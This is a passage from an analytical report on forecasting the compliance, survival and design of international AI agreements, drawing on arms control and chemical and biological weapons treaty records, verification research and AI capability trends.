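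With no known violations, the formula misleadingly gives a true rate of zero whatever the detection rate is. Suppose a treaty has 50 parties and nobody has caught any of them violating it. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record is compatible with an observed rate of up to 6%, and so with a true rate of up to about 29% if detection is 20%.

Detection also takes time. If a secret violation has a 5% chance of being detected each year, the chance that it has been detected is 14% after three years and 64% after twenty. Old treaties therefore tend to have worse records than new ones even when governments behave no differently. The oldest AI accords are three years old, so the lack of proven violations is very weak evidence of compliance.

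The correction suits forecasts of what governments will do. If a question resolves on public evidence of a violation, the observed rate is the right starting point, provided the new accord is about as easy to check as the old ones.

### Why survival needs less correction

Weak verification can also make a treaty last longer, because a government can't leave in protest at a breach it doesn't know about. Suppose a treaty has a 10% chance of a major breach each year, one in five detected breaches leads a party to leave, and 1% of treaties end each year for other reasons. With 90% detection, 2.8% of treaties end each year and 75% last ten years. With 20% detection, 1.4% end each year and 87% last ten years, even though the parties cheat just as often.

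The real difference is probably smaller, since exposed violations have rarely ended arms control treaties quickly. If only one exposed violation in twenty led to an exit, ten-year survival would be 86% with strong detection and 90% with weak detection.

Even open violations can go on for decades. Under the Vienna Document, a non-binding agreement among European, North American and Central Asian states, governments exchange data on their armed forces every year. According to the US State Department (2025), Uzbekistan last sent its data in 2003, Kyrgyzstan has sent none since 2014, and Russia stopped after December 2021. The other participants can see that the data are missing, but the agreement still exists.

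### Enough transparency, but not too much

Poor detection leaves violations out of the record and also encourages them, since a government is more likely to cheat if it expects to get away with it. Governments often refuse the inspections that would improve detection. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that inspections that would show whether a country is complying may also show its rival how to attack it.

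In their model, one state could arm secretly and the other watches for signs of it. Leaving out the discount for delay, the first state has no reason to cheat when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] · S ≥ λ · G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded, and k is what the effort costs. G is the gain from having the new weapon, compared with getting caught and punished. S is the value the deal creates by avoiding an arms race or a war, so it is the most the cheater can lose. The left side is the expected loss from cheating. It includes λ because a successful effort also becomes visible and ends the deal.

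With S at 10, G at 30 and k at 1, a λ of 0.2 requires a detection chance of at least 38%. Raising λ alone to 0.3 raises the requirement to 71%. Technologies that a country can develop quickly in secret therefore need much closer monitoring. AI may also have a high G. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) attributes the scale of American and Chinese investment to AI's potential to amplify a state's power.

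The deal must also be safe for the state being monitored. If the other side learns so much that it would do better by attacking or building up its own forces, it can't credibly promise to keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if the monitored state can safely allow enough transparency to deter cheating. When spies and satellites already provide that much transparency, no inspections are needed and the trade-off between transparency and security doesn't arise.

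Coe and Vaynman test this on three periods. Between the world wars, governments limited large warships, which took years to build in plain view, but not armies or aircraft. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how far its military stocks had run down. During the Cold War, a proposed freeze on nuclear forces failed in 1964, while SALT I succeeded once satellites could be used to count those forces. In the talks on the INF Treaty, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" and then decided it couldn't accept them on its own territory, so the two sides settled for less intrusive ones.

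Iraq is the most troubling case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that hid weapons work and guarded him. He had reason to worry, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. US intelligence also attributed the lack of direct evidence to Iraq's skill at hiding things, and in 2002 it concluded that the programmes were continuing.

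That was in effect a correction for weak detection, and it was wrong. A forecaster who assumes a government hides everything can explain away any clean record. The correction should start from documented violations and treat a refusal to admit inspectors as only weak evidence of cheating.

The three periods contain arms races that made up almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the theory covers important cases. But Coe and Vaynman chose the periods for variety, and much of the evidence is officials' statements about the risks of inspection, which could be excuses. In the case of the INF Treaty, Soviet leaders decided that their military was resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. A change of leadership might explain that agreement just as well as a change in the risks of inspection does.

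The argument still matters for base rates, because it implies that governments mostly agree to limits they can check. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) gives the example of the 1963 talks on a full nuclear test ban, in which Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. They settled on a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. The compliance record of such treaties is a poor guide to how governments would treat a limit that is hard to check.

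### Biological and chemical weapons

The conventions on biological and chemical weapons look like a natural test of the effect of inspections. Both ban a whole class of weapons and have about 190 parties, but only the chemical weapons convention has inspectors.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1975 | 1997 |
| Checks | Consultation and voluntary sharing of information | Declarations, routine inspections and a right to request challenge inspections |
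| Best-documented violation | The Soviet weapons programme | Syria's use of chemical weapons |
| How it came to light | Defectors and an anthrax outbreak | Attacks, gaps in declarations and a change of government |
| Recent US accusations or concerns | Russia, North Korea, Iran, China | Russia, Syria, Iran, Myanmar, Sudan |

A 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk gave outsiders an early sign of the Soviet biological weapons programme. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* recounts that the United States concluded the outbreak had started at a biological weapons facility. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and no Russian president acknowledged the military's role until 1992.

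Inspections have clearly helped with chemical disarmament. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, countries had destroyed all declared chemical weapons stockpiles by 2023 under the supervision of the OPCW, the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectorate. Nobody could make a comparable claim about biological weapons.

Undeclared weapons are harder to verify. The OPCW (2026) reports that its staff spent more than eleven years questioning gaps in Syria's declaration, which was never accurate or complete. In four reports, its investigators have blamed Syria's armed forces for chemical attacks. After the government fell in December 2024, staff visited more than 20 locations and found several that Syria might have been required to declare. In January 2026 they went to Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and learned that someone had already removed them.

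The OPCW knew for years that something was wrong in Syria, which is more than any organisation could have established about the Soviet biological programme, but the proof of a violation came from the attacks. Russia's alleged violations also came to light through the use of chemical weapons. The US government declared Russia in breach after the nerve agent attack in Britain in March 2018. In 2025 it accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, in Ukraine, and noted that the OPCW had found chemical agents in munitions from the front lines. A country that makes chemical weapons but never uses them is much more likely to escape detection.

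Two conventions can have similar shares of accused countries but very different rates of violation if violations of one are harder to detect. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reports US findings against Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria under the chemical convention, and Washington later added Sudan. That is five of 193 parties, or 2.6%. The Washington Times (2025) lists four countries that raised US concerns about biological weapons, or about 2%. If 60% of chemical violators and 20% of biological violators were detected, the true rates would be roughly 4% and 11%. Those detection rates are guesses used for illustration, and the accusations come from one government with its own interests.

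The two conventions are an imperfect experiment because they differ in much more than inspection. Armies have used chemical weapons far more often than biological ones, and using them reveals that they exist. Biological weapons are easier to hide because, as Daley points out, the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. This overlap between civilian and military equipment is also one reason the biological convention has no inspectors, so its poor detection is partly a result of the technology.

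Iraq's case suggests that how well inspections work depends heavily on the technology being inspected. UN inspectors there had much more access than the chemical convention normally provides, yet Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995. Inspections would probably have improved the biological convention's record, but not enough to match the chemical convention's.

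The nuclear record is more encouraging. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds no known major failure in the strongest systems, such as those of the INF Treaty and New START, although weaker predecessors missed serious violations. The strongest systems could also have missed violations that never came to light.

### What can be checked about AI

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider rules for AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. An inspector would need to establish four things:

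- the declared models and their outputs came from the work described
- those models pass the required tests
- known data centres have no unexplained computing time
- nobody has a hidden data centre

A government that wants to cheat will do so where verification is weakest. If four checks have detection rates of 90%, 85%, 80% and 30%, the overall detection rate is about 30%, not the average of 71%. This rate could differ somewhat if the government spreads small violations across several checks.

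The report describes six layers of evidence. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. More than one layer can be used for the same check. Three layers that each catch 30% of violations would together catch 66% if they were independent, but they may not be, because a government that can silence whistleblowers can probably coach interviewees too.

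The three layers that rely on people are available now, though nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect that determined governments could get around the technical layers until there is much more research and testing. They don't say when the technical layers would be ready.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives rough estimates of how soon verification methods could be ready. Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, if governments let them in. Limiting the data that flows in and out of a group of chips, so that the chips can answer users' questions but not join a large training run, would need only minor changes to existing technology. One type of secure monitoring device could be designed and tested in under two years and then added to existing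 chips. Most other methods would take years of research. These are estimates of how long the work would take once funded, so they are not forecasts of when it will be finished.

Scher and Thiergart say that physical access can often replace missing technology. But by Coe and Vaynman's argument, physical access is also what rivals are most reluctant to give. Daley applies this argument to a possible US–China agreement to declare large training runs. Monitors could learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power and which sites are used for national security work. Better analysis would help them catch violations, but it would also help them infer secrets from harmless-looking records, so the monitored government might hand over less. A breakthrough in monitoring should therefore raise the probability of an agreement by less than it would on technical merit alone.

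It also matters who does the inspecting, for the same reason. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that bilateral treaties use the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, gives the underlying count as 58 of 61 inspection mechanisms. Some treaties contain many mechanisms, so this is weaker evidence than 61 separate treaties would provide. In multilateral agreements, the parties' own inspectors are used only 53% of the time, and international bodies handle the rest.

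On that record, a US–China accord with inspections would probably send American officials into Chinese data centres and Chinese officials into American ones. An international inspection body might leak less information, but both governments would have to trust it, and the inspections in Iraq are a reason they might not. It would also struggle to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the main nuclear and chemical agencies at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

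### How much to adjust

The table applies the formula to an observed violation rate of 6%. The detection rates are judgements based on the evidence above, not measurements, and they describe what governments could detect now.

| Provision | Likely detection rate | True rate if 6% is observed | Adjustment to compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a meeting or publish a report | Nearly 100% | 6% | None |
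| Limit or register large data centres | 50% | 12% | Moderate |
| Limit training runs in known data centres | 25% | 24% | Large, or moderate once monitoring devices work |
| Ban a use of AI | 20% or less | 30% or more | Large |
| Report one's own AI incidents | 20% or less | 30% or more | Large |

Commitments to hold meetings need no adjustment for weak verification, because everyone invited can see whether the meetings happen. As the Vienna Document shows, the same is true of commitments to send regular reports, but only for whether the reports arrive. Checking whether a report is true is as hard as checking the facts in it.

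Data centres are large and use a lot of power, and few companies make the chips, so other countries have a reasonable chance of noticing an undeclared one. They are less likely to know what a declared one is being used for. Bans on particular uses are the hardest to check because many uses need only a few chips, and most of the methods that Baker and colleagues describe don't cover such uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examine more generally how the civilian uses of dual-use technology affect the prospects for cooperation.

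The formula corrects the record of the older agreements, so it should use their detection rate. The table's rates therefore apply when the past provisions were about as hard to check as the new one. If the older agreements were easier to check, the forecaster should correct their record with the higher rate and then lower the compliance estimate further, because governments will be more tempted to cheat on the new one. A 20% chance of detection each year means an average wait of about five years. In the earlier model of promises and cheating, the deepest promise that would hold was about a third smaller when discovery took five years instead of one. How much actual compliance would fall is unknown, so a wider range is better than a precise deduction.

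The survival estimate usually needs no adjustment. If the agreements in the reference class had strong inspections and the accord has none, it is reasonable to add a few percentage points to the estimated chance that the accord lasts ten years.

The forecast for the incident channel stays in the lower half of the 60% to 70% range because both governments would know if a scheduled test failed and the question already requires public evidence. A lack of alerts would be harder to interpret, since it could mean that no incident occurred or that one did and nobody called.

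## Adjusting for dual use, commercial stakes and speed

AI also differs from missiles and oil tankers in ways largely unrelated to inspection. The same model can have civilian and military uses, companies expect to earn a great deal from AI, and the technology improves within months. These features affect different forecasts: dual use mainly lowers the chance that governments will agree on a limit, commercial value makes a costly limit harder to keep, and speed can make a limit useless while it is still in force.

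### Which dual-use technologies governments have limited

Almost every military technology has some civilian use, so calling AI "dual use" isn't very informative on its own. Vaynman and Volpe instead use two variables, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the technology looks like, how much its military and civilian development overlap, how governments deploy it, and how fast someone could convert a civilian version to military use. Integration is how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy.

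The parties need closer monitoring when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. If the technology is also widely used, that monitoring exposes other weapons and trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", where the trade-off between transparency and security is at its worst.

They applied the scheme to 24 military technologies, splitting some by period to get 29 episodes. The last column below leaves out three episodes in which the winners of a war imposed limits on the losers.

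| Zone | Uses easy to tell apart? | Spread | Episodes | Episodes with negotiated limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few obstacles (long-range missiles since 1970) | Yes | Narrow | 2 | 2 |
| Monitoring reveals too much (warships, aircraft) | Yes | Wide | 16 | 13 |
| Violations are hard to detect (nuclear and chemical technology) | No | Narrow | 6 | 3 |
| Dead zone (cyber weapons, recent drones) | No | Wide | 5 | 1 |

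Governments negotiated limits in 75% of the episodes outside the dead zone and 20% of those inside it. The one success inside it was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

Technologies can change zones. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, only the missiles were in silos, and Vaynman and Volpe think this separation, along with better satellites, helped SALT I succeed. Space technology moved in the opposite direction once spacecraft could dock with satellites, because a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage it. Three rounds of US–Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

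Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. Determining whether an AI system is military or civilian could require access to its inner workings, which might expose other weapons or products.

There are two reasons not to rely heavily on the 20% figure. First, the 29 episodes exclude technologies, such as electricity, that only improve other weapons, and Vaynman and Volpe describe AI as an enabling technology of this kind. Second, assigning technologies to zones takes judgement. Chemical technology and post-1953 biotechnology score the same on both variables, yet only biotechnology is in the dead zone. Moving chemical technology there would raise the figure to two of six, while moving biotechnology out would lower it to none of four.

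The best argument against placing AI in the dead zone is that advanced models need a lot of hardware. The United Nations paper on verification predicts that their reliance on computing power will grow. Daley places large computing clusters between missiles and biotechnology, since they are visible industrial sites but may serve companies, scientists and spies at once. A cap on all large training runs would also cover both military and civilian uses, so there would be no need to tell them apart. But it would restrict much more commercial activity than a cap on military uses alone.

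Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments manage behaviour when they can't limit a technology. The incident channel manages behaviour, so it needs no adjustment for dual use.

### Whether governments abandon costly limits

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) puts OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss at $10.9 billion, so its investors are counting on much higher sales later. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together planned roughly $500 billion of capital spending for the year, much of it on AI data centres. By comparison, CFCs brought in only about 2% of revenue in the 1980s at DuPont, the largest producer.

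In the earlier model of promises and cheating, if commercial value doubles the cost of restraint, it halves the depth of the deepest promise a government will keep. If that cost then rises by 50% a year while the gain from the other side's restraint stays the same, a promise that starts at 60% of the maximum depth will be too deep to keep after about 15 months. However, the gain could rise too, because a government may fear a rival's AI more as that AI becomes more powerful.

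No study seems to have measured whether agreements on more valuable products lose members faster. The best historical comparison is probably the postwar agreements that supported the prices of sugar, tin, cocoa, coffee and natural rubber, mainly by limiting exports or buying surpluses. All five had stopped intervening in markets by the end of 1999. The tin agreements lasted almost thirty years, until the fund that bought surplus tin ran out of money in 1985. Coffee producers and consumers suspended export quotas in 1989 after failing to agree on new ones, but a coffee agreement without quotas is still in force.

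These agreements were meant to raise producers' incomes, so joining them was not purely a sacrifice. Still, the coffee case suggests that governments may drop a costly clause and keep the treaty. A forecaster should therefore apply this adjustment to the clause that costs money, and to the whole accord only if it does little else. Governments also leave agreements for reasons other than cost. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 although whale meat was a tiny part of its food supply.

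### Companies that want common rules

Companies sometimes support limits, as DuPont did once it could sell substitutes for CFCs. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. It would set standards that make military AI easier to recognise, for example by requiring separate hardware. They expect companies to join because governments would pay more for compliant products, outsiders could lose access to valuable markets, and states could help with the cost of compliance.

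In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) then proposed US legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The charge is that large companies want rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

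Even if Sacks is right about the motive, the rules could last. Companies that benefit from a rule will lobby to keep it, so a testing requirement that protects incumbents may last longer than one that everybody dislikes. A cap on training, however, would limit the incumbents' own growth. Amodei opposes a general pause, and Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause. Company heads' support is therefore good evidence that testing and reporting rules would last, but weak evidence that a strict cap would.

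### How a threshold goes out of date

Treaties often set numerical limits. For AI, the usual candidate is a limit on the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

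Better algorithms weaken such a limit, because developers can get the same performance from less computing. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing required for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would permit a model that would have taken 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty began. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a developer could match it within the limit after 16 months. To keep the ban equally strict, governments would have to halve the limit every eight months. After about four and a half years, the limit would reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts in the original draft.

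Scher and colleagues anticipate this, and their draft lets the parties change the thresholds. It also restricts research on better algorithms, though research is harder to monitor than chips. Daley points out another gap: a model can gain abilities without a new training run by using more computing power when it answers.

METR's latest figures show that governments would have little time to respond. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. If the trend continues, time horizons will grow about tenfold in a year and a hundredfold over a two-year negotiation. Amodei's proposed wait of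 60 to 90 days is shorter than one doubling.

Chemical weapons changed much more slowly than AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedures from 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. The convention's members first changed its lists of chemicals in 2019.

US export controls on computers are a closer comparison. In 1996, companies needed a licence to sell civilian buyers in China or Russia a computer that could perform more than 7,000 million theoretical operations a second. By 2002, officials had raised the limit to 190,000 million, about 27 times as high, because ordinary computers kept reaching it. The controls survived because officials kept updating the limit, but each update loosened it, which exporters welcomed. An AI safety limit would have to get tighter, so companies would have a reason to resist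 every revision.

If a limit needs seven revisions in ten years and governments have a 90% chance of agreeing on each, they have a 48% chance of making all seven. They could instead write a schedule of falling limits into the treaty, but AI progress is hard to predict even a year ahead. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, this already felt much too conservative to her because a new model had reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The November figure of 27 hours was close to her original forecast, though it comes from a harder set of tasks.

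Critics argue that these measurements exaggerate progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so tenfold increases don't all represent the same amount of progress. Models also do worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

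These criticisms matter less for thresholds than for predictions of superintelligence, because growth makes a limit outdated even if the starting level is lower than METR's tests suggest. Naam's more relevant point is that OpenAI's internal data also shows slower growth. But if time horizons doubled half as fast as METR estimates, they would still more than triple each year.

Progress could also speed up. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises a METR finding that Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot easily check that estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

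The incident channel has no technical threshold that could go out of date. Faster progress might even cause more incidents and so lead governments to use it more.

### Avoiding double counting

A base rate already reflects the features of the agreements in the class. Suppose agreements with some feature end k times as fast as those without it, and a share q of the class has the feature. The exit rate for an AI accord with the feature is then the class's exit rate multiplied by k/(1 − q + qk). If k is 2, the multiplier is 2 when no agreement in the class has the feature, 1.33 when half do, and 1 when all do.

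The table gives a rough judgement of what each class already includes.

| Class | Dual use | Commercial stakes | Rapid change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear treaties | Mostly | No | No |
| Global treaties on the atmosphere | No | Yes | No |
| Export control arrangements | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Agreements carried out by private firms | Partly | Yes | No |
| US–China agreements before 2023 | Partly | Partly | Partly |
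| AI accords since 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The nuclear treaties' exit rate of 3.4% a year implies 71% survival after ten years. Multiplying that rate by 1.5 for commercial stakes, for example, lowers survival to 59%. Multiplying by another 1.5 for dual use would lower it to 45%, but this may count dual use twice, because missiles and nuclear material are dual use too.

Dual use also overlaps with weak verification. A forecaster who has already adjusted for violations that are hard to detect doesn't need to adjust again for the difficulty of distinguishing military from civilian uses. The technology's integration into military and civilian life may still matter, but mainly for whether governments reach an agreement, since Vaynman and Volpe's cases don't measure how long agreements last.

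No study supports precise numbers for these adjustments, so the sizes below are judgements. Each applies only if the reference class doesn't already include the feature being adjusted for. The estimate for the incident channel stays in the lower half of the 60% to 70% range.

| Feature | Forecast | Direction | Rough size | Evidence behind the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual use | Governments agree on a verified limit on AI uses | Down | Halve the odds, so that 40% becomes 25% | Vaynman and Volpe's 29 episodes |
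| Dual use | An existing accord survives | None | 0 | No direct evidence |
| Commercial stakes | A costly limit stays in force | Down | Multiply the annual exit rate by 1.5 to 2 | The commodity agreements |
| Commercial stakes | A rule that leading companies want stays in force | Slightly up | A few percentage points | DuPont and the 2026 calls for pacing |
| Speed | A fixed computing threshold still restrains leading developers | Sharply down | Assume it works for one to two years | The eight-month halving estimate |
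| Speed | A threshold that governments can revise stays effective | Down | A 10% chance of failure at each revision | US computer export controls |
| All three | The incident channel is staffed and in use in 2028 | None | 0 | It limits no technology and costs little |

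## Scoring an accord by its design

Two accords in the same reference class can have very different texts. One may define every duty and provide for inspections, while the other commits the parties only to talks. Research supports raising an accord's base rate for a few design features, though less strongly than most people would guess. A feature that helps an agreement work may not make it more likely to be signed.

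### Which clauses change behaviour

The broadest evidence is the 2022 meta-analysis by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties had mostly failed outside trade and finance. It pooled only the 82 higher-quality studies out of 224. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, lists the fields without measurable benefits as the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. Studies even linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour.

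For treaties outside trade and finance, the researchers compared complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's bodies, appeared to make treaties more effective. This supports Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, who argued that deep promises need enforcement, over the Chayeses, who expected more from transparency.

The review's figures are a better measure of how clear an effect is than of how big it is. To compare outcomes as different as pollution and child labour, the researchers divided each estimated effect by its standard error to get a z-statistic, which can be higher for a large study of a small effect than for a small study of a large effect. The review also left out treaties between two countries, so it doesn't cover any treaty between only the United States and China.

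Studies found larger effects when they measured from signing than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the later legal steps do. If so, soft law could influence governments even though they never ratify it. But the pattern could also be a selection effect, if governments tend to sign when they are already changing their policies.

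### What predicts how long agreements last

In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, Koremenos (2016) found that 70% of her random sample of 234 agreements let parties withdraw, and 19% have an escape clause, which lets a party suspend a duty temporarily without leaving. Only 13 agreements have no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date. Because exit clauses are so common, a forecaster learns little from whether an accord allows exit, and more from how long exit takes.

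The Paris Agreement shows why a delay on withdrawal matters. Parties could not give notice during its first three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the exit took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. By his second term the three-year bar had passed, so he needed to give only one year's notice.

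Legal form also seems to matter. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* followed 7,966 US agreements through successive editions of the State Department's register from 1982 to 2012. It estimated that a typical Senate-approved treaty had a 15% chance of dropping out during that period, compared with 50% for an executive agreement. Assuming a constant annual rate over thirty years, about 0.5% of treaties and 2.3% of executive agreements would exit each year.

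In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) objects that many executive agreements were never meant to last. For example, the United States made four food deals with Taiwan between 1957 and 1967, adjusting the goods and quantities each time. Counting each expiry as a failure would miss a decade of steady cooperation. She adds that a long-lasting agreement doesn't necessarily demand much of its members, since the permanent convention against racial discrimination arguably required less of the United States than the temporary coffee agreements did.

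An end date can help cooperation last. In 1962, coffee exporters would probably never have agreed on permanent quotas, because African producers were growing fast and Brazil and Colombia wanted to keep their shares. They could accept temporary quotas, and by 1983 renegotiation had cut Brazil's share from 39% to 31%. The future of AI is at least as hard to predict as the coffee market, so an AI accord shouldn't score lower for having a five-year term if the parties plan to renew it.

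Research on international organisations suggests that politics affects withdrawal more than design does. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022. Countries were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from other members' or their power was declining. Tough enforcement did not make them more likely to leave, although other researchers have found that organisations with more authority lose more members, especially democracies.

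Governments carry out only about 10% of their threats to withdraw, by one calculation in the same research. In 2018, for example, Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs for the United States, and stayed. About half of the countries that do leave eventually return. When a government threatens to quit an accord, a forecaster should therefore raise the estimated chance of exit, but usually not above 50%. These figures come from organisations with at least three members, a secretariat and regular meetings, so they are a weaker guide to a telephone line between two governments.

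### Why design did not predict ratification

A study from the Alva Myrdal Centre's 2026 research sprint seems to be evidence against scoring accords by their design. Andersson Sundén and colleagues tested whether an arms control agreement's ratification gap depended on how many verification mechanisms it had, whether it had procedures for compliance and disputes, and whether it was bilateral or multilateral. None of these was significantly related to the gap, statistically. If anything, agreements with more verification mechanisms had slightly smaller gaps.

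The finding weakens design-based forecasts less than it appears to, because whether a state ratifies an accord doesn't settle whether it complies. The US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, but the United States had still not resumed testing 25 years later. The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly broke it. A clause could therefore strongly affect what governments do after joining without affecting whether they join.

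The sample is also small, and the researchers had only two days for the whole project. With 128 agreements, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation is about 0.25 or stronger. In practice the test was even weaker, because a handful of agreements account for most of the gap. One of them, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, has a recorded gap of 100% even though its negotiators chose to make it a political agreement that needed no ratification. The deal also had intrusive inspections, so including it makes verification look worse for ratification than it is.

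A larger study reached a similar result on verification but found that other design features mattered. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, by Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, examined more than 200 global environmental treaties. Monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect on how many countries ratified. Specific obligations reduced ratification, while financial or technical assistance and procedures for settling disputes increased it.

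Both studies start with texts that governments had already agreed on. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that the hardest problems may never reach negotiations or produce a treaty. The studies therefore can't rule out that strict terms make an agreement less likely.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that domestic politics probably explains the gap. They did not test this with their data, relying instead on earlier research and individual cases. In April 2019, for instance, Trump told the National Rifle Association that he would withdraw the US signature from the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapon sales. They attribute China's delays more to strategic calculation and bargaining among the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies. The longer a treaty waits for ratification, the more likely a new government is to take over first.

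The US record on climate treaties fits this explanation well, but evidence from public opinion is less clear. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a dissertation using European surveys from 1999 to 2019, links high political trust to fewer "pragmatic" exits from treaties but more "principled" ones. For an AI accord, asking which parties and agencies would defend it after a change of leader is more useful than asking about political trust.

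### How selection misleads in both directions

Governments may put strong clauses into agreements that they fear someone will break. Suppose that, without a strong clause, 50% of risky agreements and 10% of safe ones would fail, and that the clause cuts the failure rate of risky agreements to 35%. If governments use the clause only in risky agreements, the record will show a failure rate of 35% with it and 10% without it. The clause will look harmful even though it prevented three in ten failures among risky agreements.

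Conversely, a clause that does nothing can look effective if governments accept it only in agreements they already intend to keep. If 10% of those agreements fail and 30% of the others do, the clause appears to cut the failure rate by two-thirds.

There is evidence for both patterns. Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* reports that 63% of disarmament agreements give international organisations a role in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. Governments have most reason to fear cheating in disarmament. Helfer's *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (2019) cites Koremenos's finding that treaties with enforcement problems, where parties are tempted to cheat, tend to require longer notice before exit. Exit clauses are also more common in organisations that decide by majority vote, where a member can be outvoted.

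Nyarko argues for the second pattern. Presidents take the harder route through the Senate when they are more committed to a promise, he says, so the treaty form signals an intention that already existed. If so, the gap in durability between treaties and executive agreements should widen when the president has less Senate support. It widened only slightly. Treaties lapsed at a rate 73% lower than executive agreements when support was low and 69% lower when it was high. He calls this evidence preliminary.

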